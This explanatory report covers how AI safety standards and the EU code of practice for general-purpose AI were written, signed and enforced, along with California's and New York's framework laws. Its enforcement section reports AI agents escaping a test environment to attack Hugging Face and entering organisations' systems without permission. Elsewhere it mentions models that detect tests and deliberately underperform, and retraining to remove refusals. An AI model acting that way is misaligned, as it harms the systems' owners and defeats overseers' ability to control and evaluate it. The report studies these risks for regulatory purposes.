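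A more basic difficulty is that a weaker standard can do more good. If a draft required records that no smallholder could keep, dropping the requirement might bring in thousands of farms. Committees may also start with a strict draft because they expect to make concessions. Van der Ven measured strictness, not results on farms, so the study doesn't test the fourth premise. It is still evidence against treating a public consultation as proof that a standard is demanding.

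Fransen's account of 4C supports the same conclusion. The stricter labels feared that the more lenient 4C would undercut them, but they found it hard to object because 4C had come out of an inclusive process with growers from around the world.

The clothing initiative that Derkx studied did produce a strict text, but its members agreed on it among themselves rather than through public comments. Progress then slowed, partly because the heads of all six organisations had to approve almost everything. A range of views is supposed to improve a standard, but it also made this one harder to finish because campaigners and business-friendly groups struggled to work together.

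People inside such schemes tend to think better of the procedure. *How private meta-governance helps standard-setting partnerships deliver* is a case study of the partnership behind a water stewardship standard, which is also one of van der Ven's eight. Its respondents praised ISEAL for strengthening their standard and their internal processes. Their experience is some evidence, but they are not neutral judges, because they also gain credibility from ISEAL's approval.

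### Which clauses would suit AI safety standards

The clauses on openness would need little change to apply to a body writing AI safety standards. It could publish a work programme, circulate drafts and give people 60 days to respond. It would do better to follow ISEAL than the WTO in replying to comments, because a researcher who finds a way around a proposed safety test should not have to go through a national standards body. ISEAL's rule that no single group may control the vote also matters in AI safety, where a few companies employ many of the experts. Van der Ven recommends that standards bodies disclose who took part and whose comments the final text reflects. An AI body could go further and list every change that weakened its draft, with the reason for each.

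The ban on discrimination is just as suitable, but its legal reach is uncertain because the WTO treaty doesn't cover services, and many customers use AI models online, which may count as a service. A standards body that wants to treat foreign and domestic developers alike should therefore write the ban into its own rules.

Other clauses assume that somebody already knows what a good standard looks like. Clause F requires bodies to build on international standards, even unfinished ones. This makes sense for plugs, because everyone gains from a common shape. But if every country copied the same unproven safety test, they would all miss the same risks. The exception for ineffective standards would help only a body that could show the test was ineffective. The duty to avoid duplication raises a similar problem, because disagreement between two independent tests of a model shows that at least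 one of them is wrong.

A standards body can follow Clause I, on performance, only where it can measure performance. Where no agreed measure of safety exists, it may have to prescribe practices instead, such as keeping records of how a developer trained and tested a model. The words "wherever appropriate" allow this. ISEAL's requirement that every rule be auditable is harder to satisfy, and a committee might respond by keeping only the rules that are easy to check.

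Publishing a draft that contains the actual test questions can also defeat the test, because developers can train their models to answer them. A standards body could publish the method and withhold the questions, but neither code provides for this.

The timetables are also designed for slow change. ISEAL requires a review of each standard at least every five years, by which time an AI test might be several generations of models out of date. Its provision for urgent revisions is more useful. ISEAL gives the example of a ban on certain pesticides that leads farmers to switch to more dangerous ones not yet on the list. An AI body would also need to make urgent revisions if developers passed a refusal test by training their models on its exact wording.

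ISEAL's demand for evidence of results would be the most valuable clause to borrow and the hardest to apply. A coffee scheme can measure what has changed on farms. The worst harms that AI safety standards are meant to prevent may never have happened, so a standards body could not count how many it had averted. It could at least write down why it expects each requirement to reduce the risk and check the observable steps in that reasoning, such as whether developers fix the faults that a test finds.

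## How the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was written and adopted

Thirteen independent experts, rather than a standards body, wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI between September 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants commented, but the experts could settle disputed passages without a vote. The code covers general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many systems.

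### What the AI Act provides

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Council and the European Parliament each drafted some, but neither suggested a code of practice. That idea seems to go back to a November 2023 paper from Italy, France and Germany. The three governments objected to untested rules for these models and asked for self-regulation through mandatory codes. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act in the closed talks that produced its final text.

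The code explains duties that the Act states only briefly. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that such models could cause, but the Act gives no method for doing so. A company may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets these duties. A company that relies on neither a code nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

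Article 56 of the AI Act, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the writing of codes of practice. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It may invite model providers to participate, while civil society, academics and other companies may "support the process". A code should set out its objectives and contain commitments or measures, with key performance indicators "as appropriate". Participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the results.

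Nearly all of Article 56 is about writing, assessing or revising a code, so it is a meta-standard, though a less detailed one than the WTO's. Article 56 sets no minimum period for comments, no duty to reply to them and no voting rule. It mentions independent experts only among those who may support the process.

A finished code also needs official acceptance. In 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether the code adequately covered the Act's duties and publish the result. A July 2026 amendment gives the assessment to the Commission, which must take the utmost account of the Board's opinion. The Act as adopted in 2024 also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a more formal procedure.

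If nobody had finished an adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead, so even companies that disliked the idea of a code had a reason to help write one.

### Ten months of drafting

On 30 July 2024, in the week the Act entered into force, the AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the code. Article 56 required the code to be finished by 2 May 2025. An opening consultation received 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting at the end of September.

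One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk, covering its assessment, technical measures against it, and the way companies govern it internally. The AI Office chose the unpaid chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interest in the matter. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists all thirteen. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Markus Anderljung, who had earlier written with O'Keefe and Leung in favour of AI standards, was a vice-chair. Most of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU.

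The code's chairs had more freedom than the leader of a standards committee at CEN, who needs the committee to reach consensus. The chairs could keep a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes did. But the text would have no effect unless companies signed it and EU institutions found it adequate, so in practice the chairs had to write something both would accept.

| Version | Date | Form |
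|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | One document of 36 pages, with measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | One document of 66 pages, with commitments, measures and key performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments and no key performance indicators |
| Final version | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, each with its own authors |

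The first draft drew 354 submissions and the second 336. The second draft appeared five weeks after the first, and participants had 19 days to comment on the third. Standards bodies that have accepted the WTO code allow at least 60 days. The drafters hurried to meet the deadline in Article 56 but missed it by more than two months.

On the day the code was published, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credited it to the thirteen experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. On 1 August, the AI Office and the Board published their findings that the code was adequate, one day before the duties it explains began to apply.

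### What changed between the drafts

The clearest change was the third draft's removal of the key performance indicators, which the second draft had added to measure whether companies kept their commitments. The chairs told participants not to expect the indicators back, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments in exchange. This arrangement is weaker in one respect, since a company that reports on its own work has more say in what counts as success than one that must meet an indicator fixed beforehand. Article 56 permits the change because it requires indicators only where appropriate.

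The list of systemic risks also moved, having had its own section in the first draft. In the second, the drafters merged that section with the measures companies should take. In a note added to the same draft, the AI Office said that some of the material on what counts as a systemic risk might fit better in its own guidelines, which suggests that the Office and the drafters had not fully agreed on who should write the list. By the third draft, the list was in an appendix to the safety section. The list matters because a company is unlikely to test for a risk that nobody has asked it to consider.

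Other changes made the code easier to use. The third draft introduced a form on which a company can record all the required information about its model in one place, and the form is also in the final transparency chapter. Andrews writes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that an authority must request the information intended for it and state the legal basis for the request.

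The code was divided into separate chapters partly by accident. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to coordinate all the groups but never did, and the groups' approaches diverged. Two law professors wrote the copyright chapter in dense legal language, while the safety chapter had drawings and a glossary. The division later mattered when companies came to sign the code.

### Too weak or too strict

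Civil society groups and safety advocates complained throughout the drafting that the drafters deferred too much to the big technology companies. After publication, several members of the European Parliament alleged, as Andrews reports, that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute, and that the final text had weaker rules on assessing and mitigating risk. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not had a chance to comment on such significant changes.

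Model providers had better access to the chairs than other participants did. The AI Office held special workshops where providers could talk to the chairs. Most other participants could speak to the chairs live only at four plenary meetings, where few had time to speak.

One defence is that Article 56 itself gives providers the larger role. Providers are also the only companies bound by the duties, and they know the most about how the models work. The chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the companies' involvement as a strength, calling the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and suited to their needs.

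Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament and was among the members who complained, said that providers had won important concessions and therefore had no excuse not to uphold the code. Benifei also said that Parliament's negotiators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. In another statement, leading members acknowledged intense lobbying but considered the result a compromise that kept the core protections.

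Some participants had more access than others, but that does not show who obtained which change. Van der Ven could investigate this for sustainability standards because the comments were public. For the code, the chairs are among the most useful witnesses, but they agreed not to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The removal of the indicators is documented, but the reasons for the last changes are not.

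Industry groups made the opposite charge. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the final code overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. De Champris acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler, but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

The code states that it helps providers meet their existing obligations without creating or extending any, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025). That does not settle whether the code adds duties, because a document can disclaim new duties and still contain some. A better defense of the code is that the Act requires companies to mitigate systemic risks without specifying how, so any guidance they could follow would have to be more detailed. A company that thinks a measure goes too far can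 also refuse to sign the code and instead defend another approach.

The two charges are compatible, because the code can be more demanding than the text of the Act and still be softer than its own second draft. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) offers some support for each. It finds that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, a subject that gets relatively little attention in the Act itself. It also argues that the discretion left to providers, and industry's part in writing standards and codes, could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision.

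### Who signed and who refused

A company that signs the code commits to following it and using it to show that it complies with the Act. A senior executive or another person with authority to bind the company completes the form. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, which should reduce their paperwork and make enforcement more predictable. The Commission may also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign have to explain how else they will comply with the Act and can expect more requests for information.

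Signing the code does not give a provider immunity. The third draft stated that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that a gap in the code did not relieve a provider of its duty to address a systemic risk.

Companies with models already on the market had about three weeks to decide whether to sign before their duties began. The day after the code was published, Meta and Google were undecided and OpenAI was studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google later signed, though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe. The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

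By September 2026 the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had fallen to 21, and the Commission does not explain the drop there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, all large American companies, have signed the whole code, as have Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany. The other thirteen full signatories are Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is not among them.

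Meta refused to sign the code, complaining that it restricts innovation and declaring that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, also objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, as the trade association had argued. The Act still applies to Meta, so the company has to show compliance in some other way.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said at the time that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright part an overreach. For transparency and copyright, it must therefore demonstrate compliance by other means.

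Article 56 does not clearly allow a company to sign only the safety chapter, as xAI did. It lets providers whose models pose no systemic risk leave that chapter out, but does not mention the reverse. The Commission still accepted xAI's signature. In effect, there are now three codes, and companies can choose which to sign. This may have brought in a developer that would otherwise have signed nothing, but it also lets companies avoid the chapters they find most inconvenient.

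### Keeping the code up to date

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. This is useful because many of the commitments are general enough that two companies could interpret them differently. The taskforce also gives signatories another regular channel to the regulator, one that the code's critics lack.

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage revision of the code where appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge, and the plan is to review it at least every two years. That is more frequent than ISEAL's five-year cycle, but still slow for AI. According to the third draft, an updated version would apply only to companies that sign it, so making the code stricter could also lose some current signatories.

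The Commission can avoid that problem by interpreting the existing text. The final safety chapter supports this approach, since signatories accept that reading it in light of its purpose will keep it relevant as AI develops. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It examines the commitment's wording, purpose and surrounding law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist that nobody has to sign. Interpretation could, however, gradually add requirements that companies did not knowingly accept, which would strengthen the charge of overreach.

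### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them, but it could not punish anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the AI Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

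Shortly before the enforcement powers took effect, in mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the computer systems of three organisations without permission during tests. Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

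The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office and so had a direct view of the process. Virkkunen confirmed that week, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), that the Commission had used its new powers. On 1 September the Commission said that it had written to more than 30 companies, but it did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

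Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives a later date, 29 August, and distinguishes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The questions are preliminary, but an incorrect or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

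Mätzler's account also shows how the code can affect companies that never signed it. As Mätzler reads the requests, the AI Office assumes that a provider has either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. If the AI Office keeps to that approach, it will also judge Meta, which did not sign, against the code.

The Commission's language became sharper in September. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers at a briefing on 11 September to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned the power to recall them. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

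Some critics still think this is too slow. In an open letter the same month, three organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check those declarations. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

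More staff would not remove every obstacle. According to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face attack, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Companies that signed the code have also promised to manage risks during development, but the Commission's power to punish them comes from the Act.

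### A second code with far more signatures

Article 50 of the AI Act provides for another kind of code, on marking and labelling content that AI has generated or altered. Independent experts also wrote the first of these, in a similar process organised by the AI Office. The Commission published a second draft on 5 March 2026, which eased the obligations on model providers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. About 190 organisations had signed the final text by the end of July, a few days before the duties applied.

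Most of the gap between 190 and 21 signatories probably reflects who can sign each code, rather than what companies think of the codes. Only providers of general-purpose models can sign the general-purpose AI code, and few companies build such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has one section for providers of generative AI systems and another for deployers, the organisations that use them. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Lufthansa, Lenovo and the jeweller Bulgari among the deployers. Around half of the transparency code's signatories are small or recently established companies.

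The second code also requires less. Labelling a synthetic video takes some engineering, but companies don't have to decide whether their models could help someone build a weapon. This difference seems to have mattered to Meta, which signed the providers' section of the transparency code after refusing to sign the general-purpose one. Its objection was evidently to the earlier code's contents, not to codes in general.

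Supervision may be another reason. The European Commission explains that an organisation that does not sign the transparency code must show compliance by other means, and that market surveillance authorities will judge whether those means are adequate. A single accepted method is very useful to a company that operates across the EU if it would otherwise have to defend its own method in several countries. By contrast, a model provider that refuses to sign the general-purpose code has to convince only the Commission.

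A fair comparison would use the share of eligible organisations that signed. That share may well be higher for the general-purpose code, since most of the best-known American developers signed it, while the 190 come from the very large number of organisations in Europe that publish AI-generated content.

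## Rules that require AI companies to write their own safety rules

Under the EU code's chapter on safety and security, each company must set its own limits on what its AI models may be able to do, rather than meet limits fixed in the chapter. It must then keep to those limits and give the AI Office its reasons. California and New York have passed laws that take a similar approach, and six companies signed a looser voluntary version at the White House in September 2026. Food and chemical regulators used this approach long before anyone applied it to AI.

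### Regulating the plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe three stages at which a government can intervene in a firm's work. The government can tell firms which equipment or methods to use (technology-based regulation). It can set a required result and let firms choose the method (performance-based regulation). Or it can require firms to study the dangers of their own work, write a plan to control those dangers and, usually, carry out the plan (management-based regulation).

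A management rule for plugs would require each maker to work out how its products could start a fire and to write down its precautions. This would waste effort, because any laboratory can test a fuse in seconds.

Requiring firms to write their own rules makes more sense when the regulator cannot easily measure the result, and when firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single method suits them all. American meat inspectors, for example, used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and a processor sometimes has to ship the meat before laboratory results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a planning system known as HACCP. A plant lists the hazards at each stage of its work and finds the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, keeps records, and decides in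 advance what to do if it exceeds a limit. The department did not specify those limits.

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, knowing the cost of planning and P1, the expected penalty for not planning. Once it has a plan, it learns M, its own net gain from carrying the plan out, which may be negative. It then decides whether to carry the plan out, given P2, the expected penalty for not doing so. Each expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

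Suppose a safety study costs a chemical firm $2 million and will recommend a precaution that costs another $10 million and mainly protects the neighbours. M is then minus $10 million, so the firm will carry out the plan only if P2 is more than $10 million. But then starting the study commits the firm to spending $12 million in all, so it will start only if P1 is more than $12 million. If the government raises P2 alone, the firm is better off skipping the study. Coglianese and Lazer think that cases like this, in which the firm wants neither to plan nor to act, are probably the most common.

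The firm can also save money by doing a superficial study, leaving the expensive precaution out of its plan, and faithfully carrying out the rest. Neither penalty applies unless someone at the regulator can tell that the plan is poor.

A duty to plan can sometimes work by itself, if the firm's interests overlap enough with the public's. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not make them follow the plan. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Using fewer chemicals can save money, but it is less clear that delaying the release of an AI model ever does.

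In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash call a government that requires companies to write their own safety rules a "meta-regulator". A law that imposes this requirement is a meta-standard.

AI meets both conditions for management-based regulation, since success in preventing its worst harms is hard to measure and its techniques change within months. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, fewer than in the older cases. The American rule on chemical accidents, for example, covered more than 25,000 facilities, far too many for officials to study every plan closely.

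### The Seoul commitments

AI companies began writing safety frameworks before any law required it. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

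The commitments had no enforcement mechanism and let the companies set their own thresholds, but they helped make frameworks normal. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) call frameworks an established industry best practice, but add that some developers' reporting was still inconsistent or insufficient. Both the EU code and the American laws build on documents that the leading companies already had.

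### The safety chapter step by step

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The first contains four measures on the company's own safety framework.

Under Measure 1.1, the company creates the framework, describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risk and when during development it will run quick tests. It defines risk tiers and outlines the safeguards each would require. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far, and names the people responsible. If governments or other outsiders have a say in whether a model goes ahead, the framework must explain how. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model.

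Under Measure 1.2, the company puts the framework into practice. It tests and monitors the model throughout its life and carries out a full risk assessment at least once before release. It must repeat the assessment if, for example, the model's abilities change materially.

Measure 1.3 requires the company to reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. A serious incident with a similar model could be such a reason. The company must check whether its procedures suit the models it expects to have over the next year, and whether it has followed them. It must also log what changed in each update and why.

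Measure 1.4 requires companies to give the AI Office the complete text within five business days after it is approved. Combined with the two-week rule, this should give the Office a new framework about a week before the model comes out. Under the chapter, the Office cannot approve or reject the framework in advance. Coglianese and Lazer found that Canada approved fish processors' plans beforehand, while the United States checked them afterwards. They attributed the difference to the Canadian regulator having more money.

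The full assessment starts with identifying risks. Every company must examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

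The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

The company then analyzes the risk by gathering what others know about it, testing the model, tracing the paths by which harm could occur, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the skill and tools that a likely attacker would have. They must also guard against a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms. With some exceptions, qualified outsiders must also test the model.

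The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must use measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company explains why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must strengthen its safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from sale.

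The chapter lets the company choose most of its safeguards. Examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask for, and limiting access to approved customers. The safeguards it chooses must withstand attempts to get around them.

The rules on theft are much more specific. A company must be able to protect an unreleased model against attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to one million euros. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and at least 256-bit encryption. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. This part is much more like an ordinary technical standard, probably because computer security is an older field with more settled practice.

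The last step is to report to the AI Office. By the time a model goes on sale, the company must normally submit a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see how the model behaved as well as how it scored. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models. It must also report serious incidents, within deadlines that range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

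The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A company publishes summaries of its framework and reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What "state of the art" requires

A company could follow all of these steps with outdated methods, so the chapter requires the framework, the tests of the model, and the methods of modelling and estimating risk to be at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that the companies themselves accept as the best available. Companies therefore cannot keep the requirement low just by agreeing among themselves on an easy test.

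The requirement also becomes stricter as testing methods improve, even if the code stays the same. If a university team publishes a better way of uncovering a model's hacking skills, a company that keeps using the old one may soon fall short. The code does not specify how soon, or how many experts have to accept a new method before it counts, so a company may reasonably complain that it cannot know in advance what the AI Office will expect.

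The chapter requires safeguards against misuse to be "appropriate", a weaker word that the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. However, according to one of the chapter's recitals (the statements of principle at the front), appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

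Another recital says that if a company can show that an alternative method is at least as safe and more efficient, the innovation deserves recognition as an advance in the state of the art and consideration for wider use. This keeps the code from tying companies to today's methods. But equivalence is easier to demonstrate for some measures than for others. A company can show that one form of encryption is as strong as another, but there is no agreed scale for showing that a new way of supervising a model prevents as much harm as the old one.

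The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement. It publishes non-binding guidance on HACCP plans, and a processor may use other controls if it can show scientifically that they are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding anyway, and so lose the flexibility the law gives them. The same could happen with the examples in the EU code, since copying one is safer than defending an alternative.

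### Two companies and one risk

Two hypothetical companies, Harrow and Linden, have both signed the chapter and are writing their rules on cyber offence. Harrow keeps its model on its own computers and sells access to it. Linden lets anyone download its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a user needs to run the model.

Harrow worries most about a model that can carry out attacks by itself. It builds 20 simulated company networks and counts how many the model can break into without human help. A model that breaks into five or more is in Harrow's critical tier. Linden worries more about beginners using a model to carry out attacks. It gives 200 beginners a hacking task and lets half of them use the model. If that half succeeds at least twice as often as the other half, the model is in Linden's critical tier.

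| Element | What the code fixes | Harrow chooses | Linden chooses | What each must justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Every company must examine cyber offence | The model attacks a hospital by itself | A beginner uses the model to attack a hospital | That its scenarios capture the risk |
| Test | At least state of the art, with the skill and tools of a likely attacker | 20 simulated networks | A trial with 200 beginners | That the results say something about real attacks |
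| Tier | Measurable, based on abilities, with one tier not yet reached | Five networks out of 20 | A doubled success rate | That the risk below the tier is acceptable |
| Safety margin | Must allow for errors and later changes | Acts at three networks | Acts at a 50% increase | That the margin is large enough |
| Safeguards | Must resist deliberate attempts to get around them | Checks customers and monitors their use | Does not release the weights | That the safeguards are sufficient, and where their limits lie |
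| Forecast | An estimate of when a model will pass the next tier | A range of six to 12 months | A probability for each quarter | The assumptions and uncertainties |

Now suppose both companies develop models with the same abilities. Each model breaks into four of Harrow's networks and raises the beginners' success rate from 10% to 30%. Under the tiers alone, Harrow could sell its model without special safeguards, while Linden would have to hold its model back.

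Because of its safety margin, Harrow has to add safeguards before selling this model. Twenty networks are a small sample. If the model's true success rate were 25%, the rate at which Harrow's tier begins, and each attempt were independent, it would still break into four or fewer networks about 41% of the time. By acting at three, Harrow reduces the chance of missing such a model to about 9%. If Harrow had chosen no margin, or a token one, the AI Office could ask it to explain why its test misses such a model about two times in five.

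Harrow's more serious problem is that none of its 20 networks tests whether a model makes attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out, which the code includes in its description of cyber offence. Linden has the opposite gap, because a model that is little use to beginners might still let an experienced gang attack hundreds of companies at once. The AI Office could object to both frameworks on these grounds without deciding what the right number is.

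Part of the difference between the two is reasonable. The chapter tells companies to consider how they will distribute a model when choosing safeguards. Harrow can close a suspicious account or strengthen its monitoring after an incident. Once people have downloaded Linden's weights, Linden cannot get them back, and anyone with the right skills can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so it makes sense for Linden to stop at a lower level of ability. A single threshold for every company would be too strict for Harrow or too lenient for Linden.

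### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as much narrower than that bill and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

The framework duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. It covers catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without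 meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The list does not include large-scale manipulation, which is one of the EU's four named risks.

Each company must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous abilities
3. applying safeguards
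4. reviewing both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased weights
8. responding to incidents
9. internal governance
10. managing the risks of models that the company uses internally

Because the rule uses the word "describes", Harrow would have to publish its threshold of five networks but would not have to show that the risk below five is acceptable. On a literal reading, it could even satisfy the fifth item by describing a very limited role for outsiders.

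SB 53 is stricter about honesty. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Harrow could raise its threshold from five networks to ten, but it would have to do so publicly. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, and they may be the only people outside management who know that the company has ignored its own rules.

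The $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm would not carry out an expensive precaution to avoid an expected penalty that low, although bad publicity or several violations at once would add to the penalty. The duty to follow one's own framework can also encourage vague promises, because a promise to take "appropriate action" is hard to break, while a company that promises to stop at exactly five networks gives the Attorney General a clear case if it does not.

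New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the Act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports identical.

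New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours in the most urgent cases.

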